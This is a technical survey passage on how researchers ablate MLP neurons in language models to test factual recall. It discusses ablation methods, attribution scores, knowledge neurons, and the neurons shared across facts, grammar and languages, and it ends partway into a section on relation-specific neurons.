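# General-purpose and specialised neurons in language models: what is lost when neurons for factual recall are switched off

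## What neurons, factual recall and ablation are

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the computations inside such networks, often look for the parts behind a behaviour through ablation, which means switching parts off and measuring what the model can no longer do. Some have ablated single neurons in MLP blocks and tested the model on simple facts, such as the capital of France. They have found small sets of neurons without which the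 model stops giving the right answer. This does not show that those neurons held the fact, because they may help the model produce any text at all, and a lost answer looks much the same in both cases.

### The MLP block

At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector of numbers, usually a few thousand long, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token at that position and passes through every layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows the usual description of the stream as a shared communication channel, where each attention head and MLP block reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Later layers therefore work on a running sum of what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one score per token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

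Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position as it enters an MLP block (leaving aside a rescaling step). In most recent models the block computes

$$h = \mathrm{act}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\,h = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_m w_m$$

The three $W$ matrices contain learned numbers, act is a fixed non-linear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{down}$. An MLP neuron is one entry of $h$, and the value of that entry, $h_i$, is the neuron's activation on that input.

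Once training ends, the column $w_i$ is the same for every input, and only $h_i$ varies. A neuron can therefore only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the stream, though the multiple can be negative. If that direction raises the final score of "Paris", a large positive $h_i$ makes "Paris" more likely. The equation doesn't limit a neuron to one function, so the same direction might also raise the score of "French" or affect a later layer in a way unrelated to France.

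Older models, such as BERT-base, have no gate and compute $h = \mathrm{act}(W_1 x)$. BERT-base has 12 MLP blocks with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. The models that Li and Subramani studied have roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT-base. These are the neurons with a high attribution score for a given fact, where the score is an estimate, from gradients, of a neuron's contribution to an output. Dai and colleagues treated each block as a memory in which the first matrix matches patterns in the input and the activations then weight the vectors stored in the second matrix.

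### Factual recall and perplexity

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris). Factual recall means producing the object when given the subject and relation. It is usually measured by the probability the model assigns to the object's first token and the share of facts the model gets right.

The wording of the prompt matters. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) test models on each fact in several formats, including a blank to fill in, an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. All of these depend on the same triple, but the model may have to produce a city name in one format and choose between options in another. An ablation can in principle impair the model's ability to choose between options without affecting its ability to produce the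 city name.

For text in general, where there is no single right answer to check, the standard measure is perplexity. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, give the usual formula for a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's uncertainty is then, on average, the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. If an ablation cuts the last probability from 0.125 to 0.001, the product falls to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20.

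One badly predicted token raises perplexity a lot in a text of three tokens but very little in a long text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, lowering the probability of one token from 0.80 to 0.05 raises perplexity by about 0.3%. Perplexity on ordinary text is therefore a poor test of whether a model has lost one fact, but a good test of whether it has also lost something more general, because that damage spreads over many tokens.

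### Ways to switch a neuron off

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets $h_i$ to 0, which removes $h_i w_i$ from the sum. Mean ablation sets $h_i$ to its average over a reference collection of texts. Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on another input drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched input that differs only in the detail being studied, for example "The capital of Italy is" when the original is "The capital of France is".

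*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways any such replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information about the input that later layers needed, or it can "spoof" those layers by inserting false information. The network may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the inserted value may be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

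Zeroing is especially prone to that last problem, because zero may not be a neutral value. For example, a neuron whose activation lies between 4 and 6 on every text carries little information, but every later layer learned its weights with roughly $5w_i$ present in the stream. Zeroing the neuron removes that constant at every position, so the later layers receive input unlike any in training. Mean ablation would leave the constant in place and probably do no harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers, because they all share the stream.

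Li and Janson compared the standard methods with optimal ablation, which replaces a component with whatever constant does the least harm. They used a task where GPT-2-small must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss caused by mean ablation. On that task, most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. However, the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and one neuron changes the residual stream far less than a whole block does.

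The methods agree better for neurons, though how closely depends on the model. Li and Subramani ablated sets of neurons chosen for six tasks and compared the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. The correlation was 0.86 for neurons chosen by one attribution method and 0.80 for another. In a study of grammar, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the two ablations gave almost the same results in five models (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999) but much less similar results in GPT-2 (0.541). GPT-2 differs because its average activations are often not close to zero. In the other five models they are, so setting a neuron to zero is nearly the same as setting it to its average.

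No ablation method is a safe default, either. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the model Mistral 7B and found that resampling did by far the most harm. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to about 50% with means, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with values taken from random or machine-generated text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling "probably the most principled" choice because every inserted value occurs naturally, but such values can still contradict the rest of the input. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found mean ablation more erratic than zeroing in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

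The gentler methods can miss general-purpose neurons (those whose removal harms text generation across unrelated inputs). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference texts and keep what is constant, such as generic grammar processing. Suppose a neuron supports every English sentence and has the same activation on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Counterfactual ablation, which swaps one value for the other, then changes nothing, so removing the neuron seems harmless. An experiment that uses only this method can therefore make a set of neurons look more specialised than it is.

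Li and Subramani's results offer some support for this. They measured how many more points of accuracy a task loses when its own neurons are ablated than when other tasks' neurons are. With one of their attribution methods, this gap was 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation, where the means came from prompts of the task being tested. The gap differs only modestly between the two. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which relies on counterfactual ablation for 46 tasks in six models, also reports similar results with mean and zero ablation. Zero ablation is the useful check here because it keeps none of a neuron's activation.

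### Four readings of a lost answer

In an invented example, a researcher sets 50 chosen neurons to zero and gives the model the prompt "The capital of France is". The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.80 to 0.05.

On one reading the fact has gone: the model can no longer connect France with Paris, and everything else works. On another, the model has lost the relation or the question format, and would fail on any capital, or on any prompt of this shape. It may also be that general text generation is damaged, and "Paris" went along with everything else. Qin and colleagues report a real case, in which silencing three neurons removed "Paris" because it wrecked the model's output on all text. Finally, the zeros themselves may have disrupted the network, although the information that the neurons carried was never important. The drop to 0.05 fits all four. Further measurements tell them apart:

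| Measurement | Fact gone | Relation or format gone | General generation damaged | Network disrupted by the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" for Italy, same prompt | unchanged | falls | falls | usually falls |
| Unrelated tasks in other formats | unchanged | unchanged | fall | usually fall |
| Perplexity on plain text | almost unchanged | almost unchanged | rises | usually rises |
| "Paris" with average activations in place of zeros | stays low | stays low | stays low | recovers |

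Researchers can test other facts to find out whether a model has lost a single fact or a whole relation or format. If the model can't name the capital of France but still answers "Rome" for Italy, the damage is narrow. If it gets every capital wrong, researchers can ask for the official language of France in the same format, and for its capital in a different format, to see whether the relation or the format has been lost. General damage could also make the model get every capital wrong, so researchers need to test unrelated tasks or measure perplexity on plain text to distinguish it from the loss of a relation or a single fact.

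To distinguish disruption from the loss of a fact, relation or format, researchers have to repeat the experiment with another kind of ablation. General damage and disruption are the hardest to tell apart because both raise perplexity and spoil unrelated tasks. Only the second ablation can distinguish them, and the averages it uses must come from a broad range of texts. If they came only from prompts about capitals, "Paris" might recover simply because those averages still contain everything such prompts have in common. Even with broad averages, some cases have no clear answer. The neuron whose activation is always near 5 appears indispensable when it is set to zero but useless when it is set to its average, so whether to call it general-purpose is partly a matter of definition.

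Two other checks take less work. The first is a random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen neurons to show how much harm comes from removing any 50. It cannot show that the chosen 50 are specialised, since removing general-purpose neurons would also do more harm than removing random ones. The second is to see which answers gained the probability that the correct answer lost. A model that now answers "Lyon" can still name a French city when asked for one, but if it answers with a comma or a fragment of a word, something broader has failed. Elhelo and colleagues used this distinction in their method for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, looking for parts of the network whose removal changes the answer without stopping the model from doing the task.

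The readings can also be true together. Of the 50 neurons, 45 might matter only for France and five for all text. Switching off all 50 together would then show general damage, but not that 45 of them are specialised.

### What counts as one neuron

Studies define a neuron in different ways. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) defines it as one column of the first MLP matrix together with the non-linear function, which amounts to one entry of $h$. Li and Subramani count the same entries. *CRANE* (2026) treats each column of the MLP's projection matrices as a separate neuron. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts any single row or column of the model's parameter matrices as a neuron.

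The broader definitions can count one entry of $h$ as three neurons. Each $h_i$ depends on one row of $W_{gate}$ and one row of $W_{up}$, and acts through one column of $W_{down}$. Zeroing any of these three slices removes the term $h_i w_i$ from the sum, because the usual activation functions give 0 for an input of 0. The broader definitions also count neurons in the attention matrices, which have no counterpart in $h$. In a hypothetical layer with 4,000 hidden entries and 4,000 attention rows, 40 hidden entries are 1% of the neurons on the narrow count. The broad count gives 16,000 neurons, so the same 40 entries are 0.25% of the total if the method picks out one slice per entry, or 0.75% if it picks out all three.

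Published totals differ by far more than that. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 neurons on Li and Subramani's count. Qin and colleagues report that four neurons make up 3.19 × 10⁻⁸ (0.0000032%) of the total in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which implies about 125 million neurons, more than 500 times as many. On Li and Subramani's count, four neurons would be 0.0017% of the total. A claim that a tiny percentage of neurons carries a fact, a language or all text generation therefore means little unless readers know what the percentage is of, and percentages from different studies can be compared only after converting them to the same unit.

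## Attribution scores and the general neurons they pick up

Researchers have to choose which neurons to switch off for a given fact, and BERT-base alone has 36,864 neurons. Most studies choose by attribution score, and the best-known version is the method Dai and colleagues released in 2021 and published in 2022. A neuron that contributes to every answer can score as high for a given fact as one that contributes only to that fact, so the score alone can't separate general-purpose neurons from specialised ones.

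### How Dai and colleagues select neurons

BERT predicts hidden words in a sentence, so a prompt for the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) is "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. Let $\bar h_i$ be the normal activation of neuron $i$ at the blank, and let $P(v)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the value $v$ instead. The attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(h_i) = \bar h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar h_i)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

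The formula raises the neuron's activation gradually from 0 to its normal value, measures at each point how steeply the probability of "Dublin" changes, and adds up these slopes. This technique is called integrated gradients. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

Since only neuron $i$ moves, the integral has a simple value:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(h_i) = P(\bar h_i) - P(0)$$

The score is therefore the amount by which the probability of "Dublin" would fall under zero ablation of this one neuron. It has the same weakness as zero ablation, so it can be high for a neuron that carries no information about Ireland.

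In practice, a neuron's score may only approximate the effect of ablating it alone, because Dai and colleagues' program seems to have moved many neurons together. Moving one neuron at a time would take 20 gradient computations for each of 36,864 neurons, or about 6.6 million for a fact with nine prompts, but the paper reports a time of 13.3 seconds for such a fact.

For each prompt, the method then keeps every neuron that scores above a fifth of the highest score on that prompt. It repeats this for several paraphrases of the fact and keeps only the neurons that pass on most of them. The required share starts at 70% and moves up or down by 5 percentage points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons each on average. Because the method sets this range, the small size of the sets is not evidence that a fact depends on only four neurons.

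### Effects on the fact and on other facts

The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of hand-written templates. Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation, and found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.80 to about 0.57. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. They also selected neurons by activation alone, using the same two steps. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so a neuron can be very active on a prompt but have little effect on the answer.

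They also counted how many neurons two facts share. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared 0.09. When they selected neurons by activation instead, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

To see what else the neurons affect, they tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among its facts and set the neurons' columns in the second MLP matrix to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing the activations:

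| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity, erased relation | Rise in perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The erasure did much less damage to other relations, which is evidence of specificity. But those relations were also facts in fill-in-the-blank prompts, so the test doesn't cover ordinary text or other tasks. The erasure also had no random control. BERT's perplexity on places of birth was already 1,450 before the erasure, so there was little knowledge to erase.

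A further test used sentences from the web. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word hidden. Besides the fact, the two groups differ in which word is hidden. In the first group it is always the object, often a name, and in the second it can be any word. A neuron that responds to any missing name would produce the same kind of difference.

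### Why a general-purpose neuron can pass

Two neurons can have the same attribution score for a fact even if one of them also affects other facts. In an invented example, zeroing the first neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.80 to 0.60 on the prompt about Ireland and leaves "Rome" at 0.70 on the prompt about Italy. Zeroing the second lowers "Dublin" by the same amount but also lowers "Rome" from 0.70 to 0.50. Both neurons have an attribution score of 0.20 for the Irish fact because the formula uses only the prompt about Ireland. The second neuron may have no connection with capitals. It might lower the scores of common words such as "the", which leaves more probability for any name that fits the blank.

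The paraphrase filter can't remove a general-purpose neuron, because a neuron that helps with every prompt also helps with every paraphrase. It passes the filter more reliably than a specialised neuron does. Dai and colleagues added the filter because the first step also picks up neurons for grammar or vocabulary, and they assumed that sufficiently diverse prompts would not share such neurons. That assumption is reasonable for a neuron tied to one wording, such as one that responds to "capital of", but the paraphrases are all English sentences with a blank, and all have the same answer. To identify a general-purpose neuron, researchers have to vary the fact as well as the wording.

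Dai and colleagues found that facts from different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons in BERT, which suggests that few general-purpose neurons were included in the facts' sets. If a neuron appears in the sets of a fraction $q$ of all facts, spread evenly over the relations, the sets of two facts from different relations both include it with probability $q^2$. One neuron that appeared in 30% of the sets would by itself produce an average overlap of 0.09, and one that appeared in every set would produce an overlap of 1.

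This limits how often general-purpose neurons appear in the sets, but not how many BERT has. The cut-off for each prompt is a fifth of the highest neuron's score, so a neuron that contributes a little to every answer is left out, although removing it might still harm predictions on a lot of text.

### Cheaper scores

Integrated gradients become expensive in larger models. A common shortcut multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient at its normal value:

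$$\bar h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}(\bar h_i)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give this score for every neuron. The score is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the probability would keep changing at its current rate as the activation is reduced to zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers rediscovered the method under the name "attribution patching", and that it is the same as integrated gradients with a single step.

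The approximation fails when the model is already confident. Suppose the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{1-6h})$, where $h$ is a neuron's activation and is normally 1. Switching the neuron off lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.269, so the true effect is 0.72. But the curve is almost flat near 0.993, so activation times gradient gives only 0.04. Integrated gradients with twenty steps give about 0.70. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found this problem, known as saturation, in an early language model, where the plain gradients were too small to interpret but the integrated ones added up to roughly the prediction score. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives saturation as the reason for averaging gradients along the path.

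Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe integrated gradients as noisy in deep models and use a variant of activation times gradient instead. This variant needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients averaged over ten. It computes the gradient through a copy of the model with its non-linear parts replaced by linear ones. They tested it on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference.

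Arora and colleagues score each neuron by its effect on the difference between the right verb and the wrong one, so a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally gets a score near zero. Comparing "Dublin" with "Rome" would likewise cancel out a neuron that supports any city name. This keeps many general-purpose neurons off the list without identifying them. The experiment doesn't show that 200 neurons can produce a sentence on their own, because Arora and colleagues replaced all the other neurons with their average activations, which preserve whatever those neurons contribute to every prompt.

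Another shortcut avoids gradients. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, add a neuron's output to the residual stream of its layer, convert the result directly into word probabilities, and record how much the log probability of the right answer rises. In GPT2-large and Llama-7B, removing the ten highest-scoring neurons for each prompt lowered the right answer's rank, probability and log probability more than removing the top ten by any of seven other quick scores. A method that selected only general-purpose neurons could do well on all three measures.

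### Discounting neurons that recur

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, add the comparison between facts that the original score lacks. They worked mainly with instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B and made each question multiple-choice, so that the model only had to produce a letter. For each question, they computed integrated gradients over three prompt templates, shuffled the order of the options, and kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, which they call a cluster.

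They then multiply each neuron's attribution score by a weight that depends on how many clusters contain it:

$$\mathrm{ica}(n) = \log \frac{|C|}{|\{c \in C : n \in c\}| + 1}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of clusters, and the denominator is the number that contain neuron $n$, plus one. Search engines use a similar weight to discount words such as "the", which appear in nearly every document. With 100 clusters and natural logarithms, a neuron found in 98 of them has a weight of $\ln(100/99) = 0.010$, and a neuron found in two has a weight of $\ln(100/3) = 3.51$. The first neuron would need an attribution score about 350 times as high as the second's to rank equally. Chen and colleagues keep the 20 neurons with the highest product of score and weight, then delete any "common neurons", which appear in more than 30% of all clusters. This leaves an average of 12 to 17 neurons per question.

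To see what the common neurons do, the researchers checked which tokens each one's output direction makes most likely. Some promoted short function words such as "in", "and" and "to". Others promoted the names of months, punctuation marks, or the option letters B and C. Most of the common neurons were in the top layers. A common neuron need not be general-purpose, however. Every question in this experiment had lettered options, so a neuron that only helps to produce the letter B would recur across the clusters but might do nothing in ordinary prose.

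The test of the correction used 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 questions about people and organisations in six languages. Chen and colleagues zeroed each question's neurons and measured the change in the probability of the right answer, both for that question and for randomly chosen questions from unrelated fields:

| Neurons set to zero | School subjects, target question | School subjects, unrelated questions | Languages, target question | Languages, unrelated questions |
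|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.1% | +0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chosen by attribution alone | −85.7% | −85.3% | −86.7% | −48.2% |
| With the discount | −59.3% | −33.6% | −71.5% | −8.4% |
| With the discount, common neurons deleted | −27.7% | −5.0% | −56.2% | +1.6% |

For school subjects, zeroing the neurons chosen by attribution alone harmed unrelated questions as much as the question used to select them, so the neurons had no measurable specificity. Doubling their activations produced similar rises for the target question (932%) and unrelated questions (922%). After the full correction, the rises were 77% and 18%. The random control showed almost no change in any of these tests, so it would not have revealed this lack of specificity.

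The correction also removed about two thirds of the effect on the target question in school subjects, so most of the effect of zeroing there came from neurons that the model also needed for other questions. Chen and colleagues also counted how often suppression flipped the model's choice. Suppressing the uncorrected neurons flipped it on 3.8% of school questions, compared with 18.2% for the corrected ones, although suppressing the uncorrected neurons lowered the right answer's probability far more. Perhaps the uncorrected neurons supported all four letters alike, so that without them the right letter would lose probability but often stay ahead of the other three.

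The unrelated questions were also multiple-choice, so the experiment shows that the corrected neurons are specialised only relative to other questions in that format. Chen and colleagues did not measure perplexity on ordinary text for either the neurons they kept or those they deleted. The weight also depends on how often a neuron passes the attribution threshold, so a general-purpose neuron that contributes slightly to every answer but passes the threshold only twice gets the same full weight as a specialised one.

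### Recurring neurons in GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) first identified 27 neurons in GPT-2 Small by their behaviour on ordinary text, then checked whether attribution scores pick them out for facts. All 27 are among the 3,072 neurons in the last of the model's 12 MLP blocks. Seven are active on more than three quarters of all tokens. The other 20 form a group around one neuron that responds most strongly where the next token is hard to predict, and five of the 20 push the output towards words such as "the" and "and". Balogh believes the 27 neurons adjust the prediction rather than supply facts, and so calls them "routing" neurons.

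Balogh then computed integrated gradients in this block for 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27, compared with 0.18 expected from uniform random choice. Eight of the routing neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, including prompts with answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the overlap, as Balogh acknowledges. Integrated gradients select influential neurons, and the routing neurons are influential, so a fairer baseline would use other neurons with similar causal influence. Balogh did not run that comparison and regards the recurrence of the same neurons across facts as stronger evidence. This recurrence does not depend on the baseline. If the scores mainly reflected separate facts, the lists for "Paris" and "Jupiter" would differ more.

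Zeroing each prompt's 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points, and clearly lowered it in only one. The average change was a rise of 8.0 points. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the output towards function words and suppress a fact that attention has already written to the residual stream.

This result is hard to apply to Dai and colleagues' neurons, because a positive attribution score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability of the answer. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could raise that probability only if their effects interacted strongly. Alternatively, the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores and so included neurons that lower the answer's probability. Balogh does not specify whether it did. If it did, the knockout tested a different set of neurons from Dai and colleagues', because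 their threshold would exclude every neuron with a negative score.

The routing neurons are not clearly general-purpose either, in the sense of being needed to predict text. When Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons in the second group, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 31.79 to 32.44, or 2.1%. The five that push towards function words accounted for 0.2%. These neurons are active on a great deal of text and recur across facts, yet the model predicts text almost as well without them. Recurrence in attribution lists is a reason to suspect that a neuron is general-purpose, but confirming it requires testing the model on ordinary text with the neuron switched off.

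These results all come from one block of a small model. Balogh accepts that MLP blocks in the middle layers may promote correct answers during recall, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. BERT reads text on both sides of the blank, and its knowledge neurons for different relations hardly overlapped.

### Neurons for grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar instead of facts. In one test, BERT had to choose between "that" and "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". The search found one neuron for singular determiners and one for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that".

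Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and of plural words not used in the search, such as "two" and "several". It raised the probability of most singular words. The neuron therefore has a specialised function, even though plurals are very common in English text. Someone who ran the search on a fact about "these islands" might mistake it for a neuron that stores the fact.

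Niu and colleagues argue from these results that knowledge neurons don't hold knowledge. The sets of neurons found for facts and for grammar were similar in size and lay in the same upper layers of BERT, which suggests one mechanism for both. The effects were also weak. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons also followed word statistics more closely than rules. Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely too, although the word is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and only occurs more often with plurals. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words occur together.

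For GPT-2, they list about 20 neurons in the last MLP block that the search selected for some form of grammatical agreement. Four of these (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) have the same numbers as four of the eight routing neurons that recurred across Balogh's factual prompts. Lists of 20 and eight neurons chosen at random from the block's 3,072 would probably share none. Neither paper mentions the match, and it has the same weakness as Balogh's comparison, since both searches tend to select influential neurons. Still, it suggests that some neurons in this block that score high for facts also score high for grammar.

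Defenders of the method can reply that it was never meant only for facts, since Dai and colleagues wrote that it also applies to other kinds of knowledge. A method that measures contributions to an output should find grammar neurons when the output depends on grammar. Finding the same neurons for unrelated targets would count against it, but that was rare in BERT. The small effects are also compatible with the neurons storing facts. An answer's probability can fall by 29% and still be the highest, and a model may keep a fact in several sets of neurons that can replace one another, which some researchers call degenerate knowledge neurons. The point about word statistics is also weaker than it looks, because a language model learns that Dublin is the capital of Ireland by learning which words occur together.

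The reply works for BERT, but applying it to newer models would require new measurements. In Llama-2-7B, adapted to multiple-choice questions, the same kind of score selected neurons that mattered equally to unrelated school questions. Even in BERT, the low overlap only describes which neurons the search selected for each fact. Dai and colleagues did not test whether zeroing those neurons changes BERT's predictions on ordinary text.

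## Neurons shared between relations and between languages

Attribution scores measure how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Other methods ignore the answer and select neurons by when they are active, which usually means an activation above zero. Dai and colleagues had found that a neuron's activity on a prompt is, by itself, a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Later studies therefore compared each neuron's activity across languages or across relations, then switched the selected neurons off.

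### Neurons active in every language

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) used test examples that each exist in ten languages. For each example, they recorded which MLP neurons had an activation above zero at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They called a neuron all-shared if it was active in all ten versions of the example, partial-shared if it was active in two to nine, specific if it was active in only one, and non-activated if it was active in none.

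They then zeroed each class in BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, on two tasks. In XNLI, the model reads two statements and decides whether the second is true, false or inconclusive given the first. In the knowledge-editing task, an English text supplies a made-up fact, and the model answers a question about it in one of the languages. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons, XNLI | XNLI, English | XNLI, German | Share of neurons, editing | Editing, English |
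|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 0% | 96.2 |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 8.69% | 11.0 |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 13.20% | 90.2 |
| Specific | 3.12% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 4.87% | 96.1 |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 36.6 | 31.6 | 73.20% | 36.1 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 15% | 94.8 |
| Random | 75% | 36.0 | 28.7 | 75% | 11.1 |

The design did not match the classes for size, but the all-shared and partial-shared classes happen to be almost equal on XNLI. The comparison is still unfair because every all-shared neuron is active on every prompt, while a partial-shared neuron is inactive in up to eight of the ten languages. For the same reason, zeroing the specific class switches off fewer active neurons than its size suggests. If its neurons are spread evenly over the languages, only about 0.3% of the model's neurons are both specific and active on a given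 prompt. The all-shared neurons also had the highest average contribution to their block's output. A better control would zero the same number of active neurons with similar activations.

However, the number of neurons zeroed can't alone explain the result. In Llama-2-7B-chat, zeroing the partial-shared neurons (17.5% of the total) left English accuracy on XNLI at 59.1%, while zeroing a random 15% lowered it to 52.7%. The random set was presumably more harmful because it included some all-shared neurons. Zeroing every all-shared neuron (22.4% of the total) lowered accuracy to 3.0%.

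A model that always gave the same one of the three XNLI answers would be right about a third of the time. An accuracy of 3% therefore suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving any of the three. The cause could be general damage or the loss of the answer format. Wang and colleagues did not test the model on ordinary text, and they did not run the ablation on factual recall. Their third dataset asks for the capitals of countries, but they used it only to count and score the classes of neurons. In their editing task, the prompt contains the answer.

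An all-shared neuron is also not necessarily general-purpose, since the label applies to one example at a time. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept the same class over all the examples of a task, and took this as evidence against fixed types. But this criterion is very strict. The capitals dataset has 348 items, so a neuron with a 99% chance of keeping its class on each item would keep it on all 348 only 3% of the time.

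### Neurons active mainly in one language

*Language-Specific Neurons*, also from 2024, uses a measure that screens out neurons active in every language. For each neuron, let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each share by the sum over all $l$ languages gives $p'_k$, and the measure is the entropy of these values:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p'_k \log p'_k$$

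The study measured neuron activity in Llama-2 on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. A neuron that is equally active in all seven has the highest possible entropy, $\ln 7 = 1.95$. One equally active in French and Spanish but inactive in the other languages has an entropy of 0.69, and one active only in French has an entropy of 0.

The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Since entropy depends only on the proportions of a neuron's activity across languages, a neuron that is active on one French token in a thousand and never in any other language would score 0. To exclude such neurons, the method also requires that a neuron's activation share in at least one language exceed the 95th percentile, which was 0.515 in Llama-2 70B.

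The researchers zeroed each language's neurons and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In Llama-2 7B, perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. They also had GPT-4 rate the 70B model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating from 4.19 to 2.50 for French and from 3.51 to 2.29 for Spanish, but only from 2.86 to 2.76 for Japanese. When they zeroed random neurons instead, the French rating was 4.22.

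English had only 836 neurons in the 70B model, compared with 6,082 for French. The researchers suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. Another possible reason is that few neurons serve English exclusively. Neurons that are also active in other languages would have a high entropy and be left off the list.

Here perplexity should rise on French text but not on text in the other six languages, so the perplexity test covers both the target and the controls. For factual recall, ordinary text would only be a control.

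### Selecting neurons for a relation

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to facts. It looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, regardless of which company it is. It used the 12 relations in an existing dataset that had more than 300 facts each. These included people's parents, occupations, sports and instruments, companies' headquarters, the countries and continents of landmarks, and the constellations of stars.

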